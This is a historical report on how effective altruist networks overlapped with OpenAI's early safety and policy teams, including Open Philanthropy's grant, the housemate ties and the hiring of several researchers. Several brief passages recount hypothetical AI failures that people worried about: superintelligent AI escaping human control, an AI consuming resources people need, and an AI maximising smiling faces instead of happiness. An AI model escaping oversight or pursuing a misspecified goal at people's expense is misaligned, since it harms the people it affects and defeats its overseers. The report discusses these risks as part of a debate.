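# Effective altruist networks in OpenAI's early safety and policy teams, 2016 to 2020

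## OpenAI and the effective altruism movement in 2016

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a small nonprofit laboratory. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and part of it prioritizes risks from AI. Between 2016 and 2020, several of OpenAI's safety researchers and policy staff came from the movement, from Oxford institutes that study threats to humanity's survival, or from among people connected to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Many of them left in 2020 and 2021, and some founded Anthropic, a rival company.

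People still argue about how much the overlap mattered, and the argument has become political. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reported that Trump administration officials were attacking the movement by name over its part in public fears about AI.

### How a charity movement came to worry about AI

Forlini dates the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. The movement's central tool is expected value, the probability that something happens multiplied by the good or harm it would do. For example, a donor might have to choose between a programme certain to save ten lives and one with a 1% chance of saving ten thousand. The second has the higher expected value, because 0.01 × 10,000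 is 100 lives.

The founders of effective altruism developed three criteria for choosing causes, according to Karen Hao, a journalist critical of the movement, in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book on OpenAI. A cause should be large in scale, tractable (money or time makes a difference) and neglected. Providing malaria nets and working against factory farming both meet all three.

Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should make reducing these risks their first priority. The calculation is the same one a donor makes, but with larger numbers. If the future holds a trillion lives, cutting the chance of losing them all by one in a million is worth a million lives in expectation.

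Arithmetic like this will justify almost anything if the future is large enough, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, was wary of it for years. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) describes how the case for AI risk eventually persuaded him. He first heard it in 2007 and found it fascinating, but nobody with evident expertise endorsed it, and he assumed that the experts had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to make. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the main group then making the case to him. He suspected, among other things, that future AI would work more like a tool that answers questions than an agent that pursues goals.

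After moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting people who worked in machine learning, Karnofsky came to think that experts had been silent mostly because they were uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, not because they had a rebuttal. Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how AI that outstrips human intelligence might escape control. Karnofsky had expected the field to ignore the book or criticize it harshly. It became a best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky also found that staff at the research institutes generally based their arguments on probabilities of at least 1% or 10%, rather than on tiny ones.

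In May 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would make the subject a major priority. He put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, at 10% or more within 20 years. He thought a catastrophic accident was unlikely overall, but that the stakes made the risk important. He also listed the risk that he was in an echo chamber, with the movement and his closest technical advisers reinforcing his views. In these pieces he was reconstructing his own motives, and he acknowledged that a changing social circle had played a part, though he thought a minor one.

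### The organisations

GiveWell looks for charities that do a great deal of good per dollar and recommends them to donors. In 2011 it formed a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy grew out of that partnership. It makes grants, mainly with the couple's money, and separated from GiveWell in June 2017. (Since 2025 it has called itself Coefficient Giving.)

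The Centre for Effective Altruism, which started in Oxford, supports the community by holding conferences and helping local groups. 80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of hours in a working life, gives career advice. It became a full-time organisation in 2012, a year before the term "effective altruism" came into prominent use.

Two institutes did research on AI risk. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, which studied existential risk and AI governance and closed in 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budget of each at about $1 million. That year Elon Musk gave $10 million,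 about five times their combined annual budgets, to the newer Future of Life Institute to pass on to researchers.

These people and organisations formed a network without clear boundaries. Not everyone at FHI or MIRI would have called themselves an effective altruist, but Karnofsky judged in 2016 that most organisations working on AI risk had connections to the movement.

### OpenAI's founding, size and legal form

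OpenAI was founded outside this network. OpenAI (2015) announced the organisation on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company with no need to make money for shareholders. Its co-chairs were Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, became research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. The backers included Musk, Altman, Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel and a few companies, but no effective altruist organisation. Together they committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the first few years.

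OpenAI was small. In a July 2017 email, which OpenAI (2024) released during its legal fight with Musk, Sutskever counted 55 staff and hoped for 200 by January 2020. An undated OpenAI mission page lists 60 full-time staff. At that size, five people are a twelfth of the organisation, so a handful of hires from one circle could have much more influence than they would at Google.

OpenAI was solely a nonprofit for a little over three years. By 2019 the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power. OpenAI (2019) set out a hybrid in which a new company, OpenAI LP, would take investment and employ most of the staff, while the original nonprofit's board kept control. Under the "capped-profit" model, the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI LP then had around 100 employees working on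 capabilities, safety and policy, but OpenAI did not publish a headcount for each area.

A deal with Microsoft followed in July. Kahn (2019) observed in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that this was an odd turn for a laboratory founded to oppose corporate control of AI.

### What the founders already feared in 2015

Months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought a machine without malice might still use up resources that people need while pursuing some unrelated goal, and that most goals would give it a reason to. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic. A second post, available in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts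 1 & 2*, argued for regulation.

In June 2015, the Future of Life Institute's *Sam Altman Investing in AI Safety Research* reported Altman's remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. This sounds like a joke, but in the same remarks Altman said that in President Obama's place he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research.

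Public statements can be for show, so the private emails that surfaced in Musk's lawsuit are better evidence. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anything could stop humanity from developing AI (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He thought the answer was almost certainly no, so he preferred that someone other than Google do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" with a nonprofit owning the technology. A month later, he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and Musk replied "Agree on all" (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*). In November, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

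Musk had shown his concern about AI by pledging $10 million in January 2015, about a week after AI experts published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial (KVPR, *Experts Petition To Keep Computers On Humanity's Side*, 2015). In the interview that accompanied OpenAI's launch, excerpted in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*, he mentioned having had "concerns about AI for some time".

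The launch announcement expressed the same worry more mildly. OpenAI wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". It also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) copied that wording on the day of the announcement, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it the next day. The sentence on OpenAI's website now lacks the word "safely". OpenAI may have cut it within a week, since the blogger Scott Alexander quoted the shorter wording on 17 December, though he may have trimmed the quotation himself.

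Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) criticised OpenAI's plan to share AI openly but accepted that its motive was good. Musk and Altman hoped that if everybody had AI, the many decent users would hold the few bad ones in check. Alexander answered that this assumes people can control the AI. If AI progressed quickly from animal-level to superhuman, and safe systems took longer to build than unsafe ones, publishing the designs would let the least careful developers get there first. He conceded that if progress were slow and control easy, openness would be a good defence against one company holding all the power. He didn't think that benefit was worth the risk, and he was baffled that people who had read Bostrom thought it was.

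The founders were less attached to openness than they sounded. In an email that OpenAI has since published, Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and Musk answered "Yup".

Open Philanthropy had no formal role in OpenAI until 2017, when it made a $30 million grant that came with a board seat for Karnofsky. Altman's June 2015 plan, as reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives*, proposed Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, as one of five people to put in charge of the technology. But Moskovitz was not among the backers OpenAI announced that December, and in May 2016 Karnofsky was still describing OpenAI from the outside, as the project on which Musk was now spending his time and money. There was informal contact by then. According to a Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima, Brockman was visiting the San Francisco group house where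 Karnofsky lived by early 2016, and became interested in some of the movement's ideas through him.

### What counts as a tie

A documented tie is a link that the person, an employer, a funder or an established news outlet has stated publicly. It can be declared, institutional or social. The definition is narrow because so many people read the same book and visited the same houses that it is easy to overcount members of the network.

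Three invented people illustrate the difference between declared, institutional and social ties. Ruth signs the Giving What We Can pledge and writes on her website that she is an effective altruist, so her tie is declared. Tomas works as a researcher at FHI for two years before OpenAI hires him, and never mentions effective altruism. His tie is institutional, as a grant or an advisory role would be. Mei rents a room in a house with two Open Philanthropy employees, and a newspaper reports it, so her tie is social.

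Ruth's pledge is decent evidence of what she believes. Tomas's job is weaker evidence of his beliefs, since people take research posts for many reasons, but it does show who could have trained or recommended him. Mei may have heard the arguments at home every night or hardly at all. None of these ties is evidence that the person acted on the network's behalf at OpenAI, which would have to be shown separately. Here, "the cohort" means the safety and policy staff of 2016 to 2020 who had at least one such tie.

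Sharing a worry about AI does not count as a tie in this report. If it did, Altman and Musk would both have belonged to the network before they founded OpenAI, and the network's influence on the company would be true by definition. People who shared the worry also did not have to agree on what to do about it, as Alexander's quarrel with the founders shows. But counting ties will miss some influence. Altman, OpenAI's co-chair, had picked up an idea from the network by reading a book by Bostrom, who ran FHI, without any job, grant or friendship connecting them.

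### Timeline, 2015 to early 2021

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | AI experts publish an open letter on keeping AI beneficial; Musk pledges $10 million to the Future of Life Institute |
| May and June 2015 | Altman and Musk discuss a nonprofit AI laboratory by email |
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI announces itself |
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy announces its $30 million grant to OpenAI |
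| February 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI's board |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter, a statement of principles |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces its capped-profit company |
| July 2019 | OpenAI and Microsoft announce their deal |
| Late 2020 to early 2021 | The research chief Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues leave OpenAI, by the account in To Vima, to start Anthropic |

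## Three views of how much the network mattered

OpenAI employed people with ties to the network. The three views differ on what OpenAI would have been like without them. On the influence view, it would have done far less safety and policy work, or based that work on different beliefs. On the shared-worry view, it would have hired other people with the same fears and done much the same things. On the legitimacy view, it would have behaved the same way but had a worse reputation among people worried about AI.

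People can combine these views. For example, someone might think that the network supplied most of OpenAI's safety research but had no say over its deals with investors.

### The influence view

People who think the network shaped OpenAI disagree about whether that was a good thing.

Those who approve point out that in 2015 the two main alignment research institutes were tiny and neither built leading AI systems. If you think alignment is urgent, you want people working on it where those systems are built. Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason for its 2017 grant, saying it hoped to "help play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance issues". *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) quotes this passage while criticizing the grant. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, still reasons this way. That July he argued that a leading AI company can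 develop cheap safety measures for rivals to copy and try out policies that governments could later require. He was talking about Anthropic, but the argument would apply equally to OpenAI in 2017.

The journalist Karen Hao objects to effective altruism's influence at OpenAI. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI* (2025), she uses the name "Safety clan" for the employees most worried about AI catastrophe, and writes that many of them were early adherents of effective altruism. She describes the movement as insular, though it professed independent thinking. Its members in Silicon Valley largely worked, lived and dated among themselves. It offered newcomers the prospect of jobs and money, and they absorbed its dogmas and vocabulary, including "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Many people stopped calling themselves effective altruists after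 November 2022, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor to the movement, collapsed in a fraud, but Hao thinks the friendships, values and jargon survived.

She also criticizes the movement's opponents. In her account, the "Doomers", who feared advanced AI, and the "Boomers", who wanted it as fast as possible, both treated its arrival as close to inevitable and claimed the moral authority to control it themselves. She adds that several of the techniques behind OpenAI's commercial success began as safety projects.

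Much of what Hao says about insularity concerns 2021 and 2022, after many of the cohort had left OpenAI. She cites estimates that the movement's donors gave more than $100 million to AI safety research in each of those years, up from an average of less than half that over the previous seven years. The earlier community was smaller and had less money, and it may have been more or less insular. Hao also writes that this brand of AI safety had been part of OpenAI "from the very beginning", which is consistent with the shared-worry view.

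The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, goes further and calls the movement a dangerous cult. Torres recalls a colleague at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk saying in 2019 that effective altruism was "the devil". Torres strongly disagreed then but mostly agreed within months. Torres objects partly to how the movement reasons. If only the overall consequences matter, a harmful job becomes acceptable once it pays for enough good. MacAskill had encouraged Bankman-Fried to "earn to give", or take a lucrative job and donate the proceeds, and Bankman-Fried is now serving 25 years in prison. The same reasoning could justify working at an AI company you believe is dangerous if you expect to make it a little safer.

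Torres describes Anthropic as "basically an EA organization" and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "among the very first EAs". In a later essay, *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), Torres blames "dangerous ideologies" for the effort to build a "Digital God". TESCREAL is an acronym for a group of beliefs that includes transhumanism and effective altruism.

Another objection comes from the religious scholar Isaac May, who is quoted in spiked's *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* (2026) as saying that "having any community with such authority over the future of technology is perilous". By that argument, the network's influence would be a problem even if all its ideas about AI were right.

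### The shared-worry view

On one view, OpenAI would have had plenty of staff with ties to the network even if the ties had done nothing. Sam Altman and Elon Musk feared superhuman AI before they founded OpenAI, and founders with that fear will look for staff who take it seriously. In 2016 few people had both the technical skill and the worry, and many of them knew each other. Similarly, a hospital that recruits specialists in a rare disease will end up with doctors who have met at the same conferences, even though it hired them for their expertise.

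Dario Amodei's early life fits the view fairly well. 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times profile, reports that in 2007 he was excitedly telling a school friend about Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicts that machines will surpass human intelligence. He expected this to happen before 2040. Giving What We Can was not founded until 2009. In 2014 he joined the Californian laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu to work on speech recognition, and by about 2015 he was warning colleagues that AI might quickly overtake the human brain and escape its developers' control. He then moved to Google's AI research group and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper on practical ways AI systems go wrong. Any leading laboratory might have wanted to hire him.

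But his worry had some connection to the network. According to the same summary, he read blogs such as *Overcoming Bias*, where he encountered theories of existential risk from AI and the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. People can pick up a fear from a community's writings years before they join it, or without ever joining.

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said that he and the group at OpenAI who later co-founded Anthropic had been among the first to recognize the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI systems keep improving as developers give them more data and computing power. In his account, the group formed around a technical conviction, though its members could also have shared a philosophy.

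### What the Amodeis have said about the label

Both Amodeis decline to call themselves effective altruists. Daniela Amodei, who also worked at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's president, told Wired in March 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and said her impression was that it was "a bit of an outdated term". She was warmer in 2026, when she told TIME that her position was more like overlapping with a political ideology without having a political affiliation. The forum user anormative compared the two statements in *anormative's quick takes* and saw a notable change. One commenter called both statements reputation management after FTX. Another thought that people had laughed at the first answer so much that she could no longer maintain it, but that the second was also more accurate.

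Many readers found the Wired answer hard to believe because Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky. TIME, as quoted by anormative, reported that the Amodei siblings had never publicly embraced the effective altruist label but had begun donating to GiveWell in their twenties. Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding website described them both as excited about effective altruism.

Dario Amodei has said publicly that he is not an effective altruist but agrees with some of the movement's ideas, according to 凤凰网's summary of the November 2026 profile. An essay he published with GiveWell in 2010 gives a sense of which ones. He had $10,000 to donate and was choosing between VillageReach, which improved vaccine delivery in Africa, and Stop TB, which treated tuberculosis. GiveWell estimated that VillageReach averted an infant death for about $545 and that Stop TB averted a death for between $150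 and $750. He chose VillageReach anyway, because Stop TB's money passed through so many governments and clinics that he couldn't tell what each dollar achieved. Effective altruists reason the same way, and he was doing so before the movement's name had caught on.

Amodei's stated reasons for working on AI are more personal. His father died of hepatitis C in 2006, when treatments cured only about half of patients, and a few more years of medical progress might have saved him. Amodei moved from theoretical physics into biology, and later came to see AI as a way to speed up all of science. He also dislikes being cast as a pessimist, and has claimed that Anthropic has often described AI's benefits better than self-described optimists have (Fortune, 2025).

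Journalists haven't settled on how to describe Dario Amodei. Estadão's *Quem é Dario Amodei, o CEO da Anthropic*, published shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, still called him an adherent of effective altruism.

These denials are weak evidence about what anyone believed in 2016, because they came after the FTX scandal had made the label embarrassing, when the Amodeis were running a company that wanted customers and investors of every political kind. Both siblings still have ties to the network through donations or friendships, even though they refuse the label. But a donation to GiveWell doesn't show that the donor accepted all of the movement's philosophy.

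### The legitimacy view

Some of the harshest critics of the network's dealings with OpenAI were members of the network or close to it. In April 2017, soon after Open Philanthropy announced its grant, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman argued that the money mattered too little to OpenAI to be the point of the deal. He thought OpenAI gained the visible support of a funder that effective altruists trusted.

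Commenters disagreed. One, who disclosed a friendship with the person who most closely linked the two organisations, asked whether OpenAI needed legitimacy, since it had money, famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Another couldn't think of anyone who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman replied that he worried more about newcomers a year later than about people who already followed AI safety. A newcomer deciding where to work or donate, he said, would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and hear no clear criticism of it from other groups that Open Philanthropy funded. They would mistake this silence for a consensus that OpenAI was a good bet.

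The argument resumed online in 2024. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying it could no longer trust what he told it, and he returned within days. Critics took this as proof that the network had achieved very little in its years of trying to influence OpenAI from inside. They said anyone should have expected OpenAI to put growth ahead of safety, because companies rarely turn down huge profits. They also said the network's connection to OpenAI had made the company look responsible and encouraged people who cared about safety to work there.

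Others thought this was hindsight. When the board dismissed Altman, prediction market bettors considered it plausible that he would stay out, so the board's power had not obviously been fake. One participant thought the grant had been a reasonable purchase and the mistake was failing to keep the board seat. Another still thought working from inside had been worth trying. A third pointed out that nobody could judge the grant without knowing what Karnofsky did on the board and what OpenAI would have done without him.

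A senior job at OpenAI did not guarantee control either. By 2018 Dario Amodei was one of its most important research leaders. That December the researcher Joshua Achiam urged Altman not to make Amodei chief ethics officer, according to 凤凰网's summary of the profile. Achiam wanted people with different views, preferably including outside experts, to share the oversight, so that a research leader wouldn't be judging his own compliance. Many of the cohort also eventually left, which they would have had less reason to do if they had been getting their way. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic's founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leadership wasn't taking safety seriously enough.

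### Five points on which the views part

| Disputed point | Favours the influence view | Favours the shared-worry view | Favours the legitimacy view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many staff had ties, and of what kind | Most safety and policy staff had ties before they joined, many of them declared | Few had declared ties, and colleagues without ties did the same work | Many had ties, but few of them held real authority |
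| Whether ties got them hired | People in the network recruited or recommended them, and equally strong outsiders missed out | Their earlier work explains the job offers | Open Philanthropy's support attracted them to OpenAI |
| Whether the grant and board seat changed decisions | OpenAI changed a plan because Karnofsky or Open Philanthropy pressed it to | OpenAI was already going to do what Open Philanthropy wanted | No decision changed, but OpenAI's reputation improved |
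| Whether the research and policy ideas came from the network | People in the network proposed them first and brought them to OpenAI | OpenAI's founders or unconnected researchers already had them | OpenAI adopted them in public and ignored them when they became costly |
| Whether the cohort restrained OpenAI or sped it up | OpenAI slowed down or sped up because of work that only the cohort was pushing | Laboratories without such a cohort behaved much the same | The cohort objected and OpenAI went ahead |

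The number of people on a safety team with ties to the network is hard to interpret without knowing how common those ties were among qualified applicants. Suppose six of ten team members had ties. If six in every ten qualified applicants did too, OpenAI could have expected the same proportion by ignoring ties. Nobody has a list of everyone OpenAI might have hired in 2016, so the best available comparison is with colleagues who did similar work and had no ties.

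The network's effect on hiring is also hard to judge, because a friend can recommend someone who would have got the job anyway. An email in which a manager says that a recommendation decided a hire would be strong evidence that the network mattered. Evidence that two people shared a house before one of them joined OpenAI would be much weaker.

Karnofsky's influence through his board seat is hard to judge because board meetings are private, and a director who talks a chief executive out of a bad plan may leave no trace of it. The lack of known examples is therefore only modest evidence that he had little influence. It is stronger evidence where emails or court documents cover a decision in detail and he doesn't appear in them.

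Ideas can also spread without personal ties, as Bostrom's did when Altman read *Superintelligence*. To credit the cohort with an idea, you would want evidence that OpenAI adopted it after they arrived and because they argued for it.

The last point divides even people who agree that the network had influence. If safety research produced the methods that made OpenAI's products sell, as Hao suggests, the cohort may have sped up what it feared. There is also evidence of restraint. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, says that Dario Amodei pushed for reviews of "information hazards", findings that could do harm if published, while OpenAI was still encouraging staff to share their research. It also says that his safety team feared GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had not yet started training, might reach AGI, and that this fear delayed a $1 billion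 investment from Microsoft for months. A delay that long means someone took the team's concerns seriously, though Microsoft still invested.

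## Safety researchers with ties to the network, and how they were hired

In July 2017 OpenAI's safety team consisted of Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Amodei told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) that a third researcher would start within weeks. Amodei and Christiano had both been advising Open Philanthropy and living with Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, so for a short time everyone on the team had a documented tie to the network.

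At least one later recruit to the team, Daniel Ziegler, also had a tie to the network. So did Amodei's sister Daniela, who wasn't a safety researcher but spent part of her time at OpenAI on recruiting. The four came to OpenAI by different routes, and the ties mattered more in some cases than in others.

### Dario Amodei before OpenAI

Amodei had given to charities in the developing world since 2006, and he found GiveWell in 2008 through a link on an economics blog. After several long conversations with him, GiveWell's staff invited him to write up his choice between VillageReach and Stop TB, which became his 2010 essay *My donation for 2009*. He said he had tried to remember that the choice deserved as much effort as a $10,000 purchase for himself.

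He also helped GiveWell find an employee years before OpenAI hired him. A former GiveWell analyst recalls in *A personal history of involvement with effective altruism* (2013) that Amodei, a friend from high school, had explained utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most total welfare. In 2009 Amodei recommended GiveWell's website to the analyst, who volunteered for GiveWell in 2011 and joined its staff in 2012.

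By then GiveWell was consulting Amodei about science. GiveWell's *December 2, 2012 meeting about meta-research* (2012) records a discussion among nine people about what is wrong with the way universities fund and organise research. They included Karnofsky, Amodei, then at Stanford's medical school, and Christiano, then a theoretical computer scientist at Berkeley. So OpenAI's first two safety researchers and its future board member knew each other three years before the company existed. Amodei also took part when Karnofsky and Cari Tuna interviewed a biochemist about science policy in January 2014, and GiveWell's *A conversation with Dr. Bruce Alberts on January 29, 2014* (2014) lists him as "Scientific Advisor, GiveWell". This role gave him an institutional tie to GiveWell two and a half years before he joined OpenAI.

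Between those two meetings, in October 2013, Amodei and Karnofsky went to MIRI to discuss its strategy. MIRI (2014) introduced them and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student, as "three additional members of the effective altruism community". MIRI's description is the clearest early use of the label for Amodei. All the participants approved the published list of disagreements, but they may not have been asked about this description.

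Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, disagreed with Amodei, Steinhardt and Karnofsky about a lot. He described an AI that covers the universe with smiling faces because it maximises their number instead of human happiness. Amodei and Steinhardt thought failures of this kind were implausible. They also expected that people could examine the inside of a question-answering AI fairly easily, whereas Yudkowsky expected its workings to be opaque at first. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it would be fairly easy to get people to do something useful about safety, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard.

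By 2017 Amodei had spent years around the network, but he hadn't adopted the views of MIRI, its best-known AI risk institute. He told Wiblin that an AI could destroy humanity if people handled safety badly enough, but he rejected the idea that this was the default. He said there was perhaps a better than even chance that making AI safe would turn out to be straightforward. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the next smoke comes from a barbecue. He was also suspicious of safety research that nobody could test by experiment, because he thought people fool themselves too easily.

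### The house on Delano Avenue

By early 2016 Amodei was working at Google and living in a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco with Daniela and her fiancé, Karnofsky. Greg Brockman started visiting the house through Daniela. According to the Wall Street Journal account in To Vima, the two were friends from Stripe, where he had been one of the earliest employees, so he got to know the household through work rather than effective altruism.

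When OpenAI was only a few months old, Brockman, one of its founders, argued about how to build AI with Amodei and Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy. Brockman said that if the technology was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted that broadcasting the most dramatic predictions was wise, and Amodei thought it better to tell the government first. Brockman came away believing that the other two didn't want the public to know.

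The Journal based this on interviews with current and former employees and people close to the leaders, conducted about ten years after the event, during a feud between OpenAI and Anthropic. Brockman's memory of the argument may have sharpened as relations between the companies worsened. The evidence for the living arrangements is better. When Open Philanthropy (2017) announced its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei were former roommates. Open Philanthropy didn't give an address, so Christiano may have lived on Delano Avenue or in a later house.

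Brockman had already tried to recruit Amodei in 2015, when he wanted him and another of the housemates for OpenAI's founding team. Neither joined at the time, which suggests that friendship alone was not enough to bring Amodei to OpenAI.

Amodei joined around July 2016. To Vima reports that the researchers OpenAI had assembled impressed him. He gave Wiblin much the same explanation a year later, and added that OpenAI was a good environment for thinking about safety alongside ongoing AI research. Neither reason involves Karnofsky or the movement. But people rarely tell an interviewer that a housemate persuaded them to take a job, and Amodei had been discussing AI with Karnofsky for years.

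OpenAI had good reason to hire Amodei. He had a physics doctorate from Princeton, and his thesis had won a national prize. He had helped lead Baidu's Deep Speech 2 project, which MIT Technology Review named one of the ten breakthrough technologies of 2016. He had also just co-led *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Christiano co-authored. By November 2017 he was Team Lead for Safety Research, according to TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017), and he later became OpenAI's research director.

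### Paul Christiano

Christiano studied mathematics at MIT and earned a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley, according to NIST (2024), the US standards agency that later employed him. As an undergraduate he co-wrote a paper on quantum money, which the laws of physics would make impossible to forge. He also wrote extensively online about alignment. Amodei said in 2017 that Christiano had probably done as much as anyone to get people thinking clearly about the problem and to connect it to the AI systems of the day.

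His connection to effective altruism dated back to at least the 2012 meeting. The former GiveWell analyst met him through Less Wrong, a discussion site about rationality, and described him in 2013 as having "thought a great deal about rational altruism". *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (jefftk, 2013) transcribes a recorded phone call he joined that August with Karnofsky, Wiblin and two others. They discussed how to choose causes when the indirect effects of a good deed might matter more than the direct ones. For example, saving a child from malaria could also make the child's country slightly richer decades later.

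80,000 Hours later advertised an interview with Christiano by calling him a "legendary thinker in the effective altruism and rationality communities". This is weak evidence that he belonged to them, since podcast hosts tend to flatter their guests and a community can admire someone who isn't a member. Open Philanthropy disclosed firmer ties in March 2017, when it said that he was one of its technical advisers and lived with its executive director. Filan (2021) also introduced him as a research associate at FHI, but didn't say when that role began, so it may not go back to his years at OpenAI.

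The sources differ slightly about when Christiano arrived and what he did. Filan says he went to OpenAI after finishing his doctorate in 2017, but Open Philanthropy was already calling him an OpenAI researcher that March. The OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in September 2026, says he led alignment research from 2017 to 2021. That may overstate his role in the early years. Amodei was running the safety team in late 2017, and Christiano writes in *AMA* that he ended up managing the alignment team because another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, left.

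It is unclear from these accounts who recruited him. Amodei is the obvious guess, since he was building the team and told Wiblin that he was involved in hiring for safety. The two had just written a paper together, and they were housemates by March 2017 at the latest. If Amodei did recommend him, it may be impossible to tell whether he did so because they had worked together or because they lived together. Academic researchers often hire their co-authors without any shared movement being involved, but it is unusual that these two were also advising the same funder.

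### Daniela Amodei

Brockman recruited Daniela Amodei to OpenAI himself. The Journal places this in the year after she married Karnofsky, probably 2018, since their wedding website was from 2017. She had a range of duties, including recruiting and managing engineers, and later co-led the language-model project with the researcher Alec Radford.

Her tie to the network was close, because her husband ran Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board. But Brockman had known her since their days at Stripe, and a start-up executive who could manage engineers was useful to a growing laboratory regardless of her marriage. Her recruiting work could have given the network some influence over hiring, but the Journal didn't report that she steered jobs towards anyone, and OpenAI already had two safety researchers with ties to the network before she arrived.

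### Daniel Ziegler

Of the four, only Ziegler has said explicitly that the movement led him into the field. "I really came to AI and AI safety in particular through effective altruism," he said in Wiblin and Harris (2018), *PhD or programming?*. Near the end of a computer science degree at MIT, he was wondering which careers would do some good and became convinced that AI might soon have a huge effect on the world.

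He had almost no experience of machine learning. His undergraduate research was in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program works, and he had helped to prove that a file system would never lose its users' data. Stanford still accepted him for a doctorate in machine learning. He took leave after two weeks, partly because he had a lot to catch up on and partly because he had no safety research idea of his own that seemed likely to make a difference.

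After a couple of months off, Ziegler decided to apply to OpenAI and MIRI as an engineer. He spent about six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interview. Joshua Achiam, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, had compiled a list of about 50 important papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Ziegler and a housemate read one or two a day. Ziegler picked a handful and tried to reproduce their results, sometimes coding for 12 hours a day until the programs worked.

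Both organisations offered Ziegler a job, and he chose OpenAI because he thought its safety team had the most promising approach. He joined around mid-2018 as a research engineer, turning other people's ideas for training AI into working experiments. He told Wiblin that OpenAI had wanted him mostly because he did very well in the interview. Applicants needed a good enough background to be considered, he said, and then had to quickly write machine-learning code that ran.

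Ziegler applied to a safety team because of effective altruism, and by his account he was hired mainly because of the six weeks of coding.

### 80,000 Hours and its podcast

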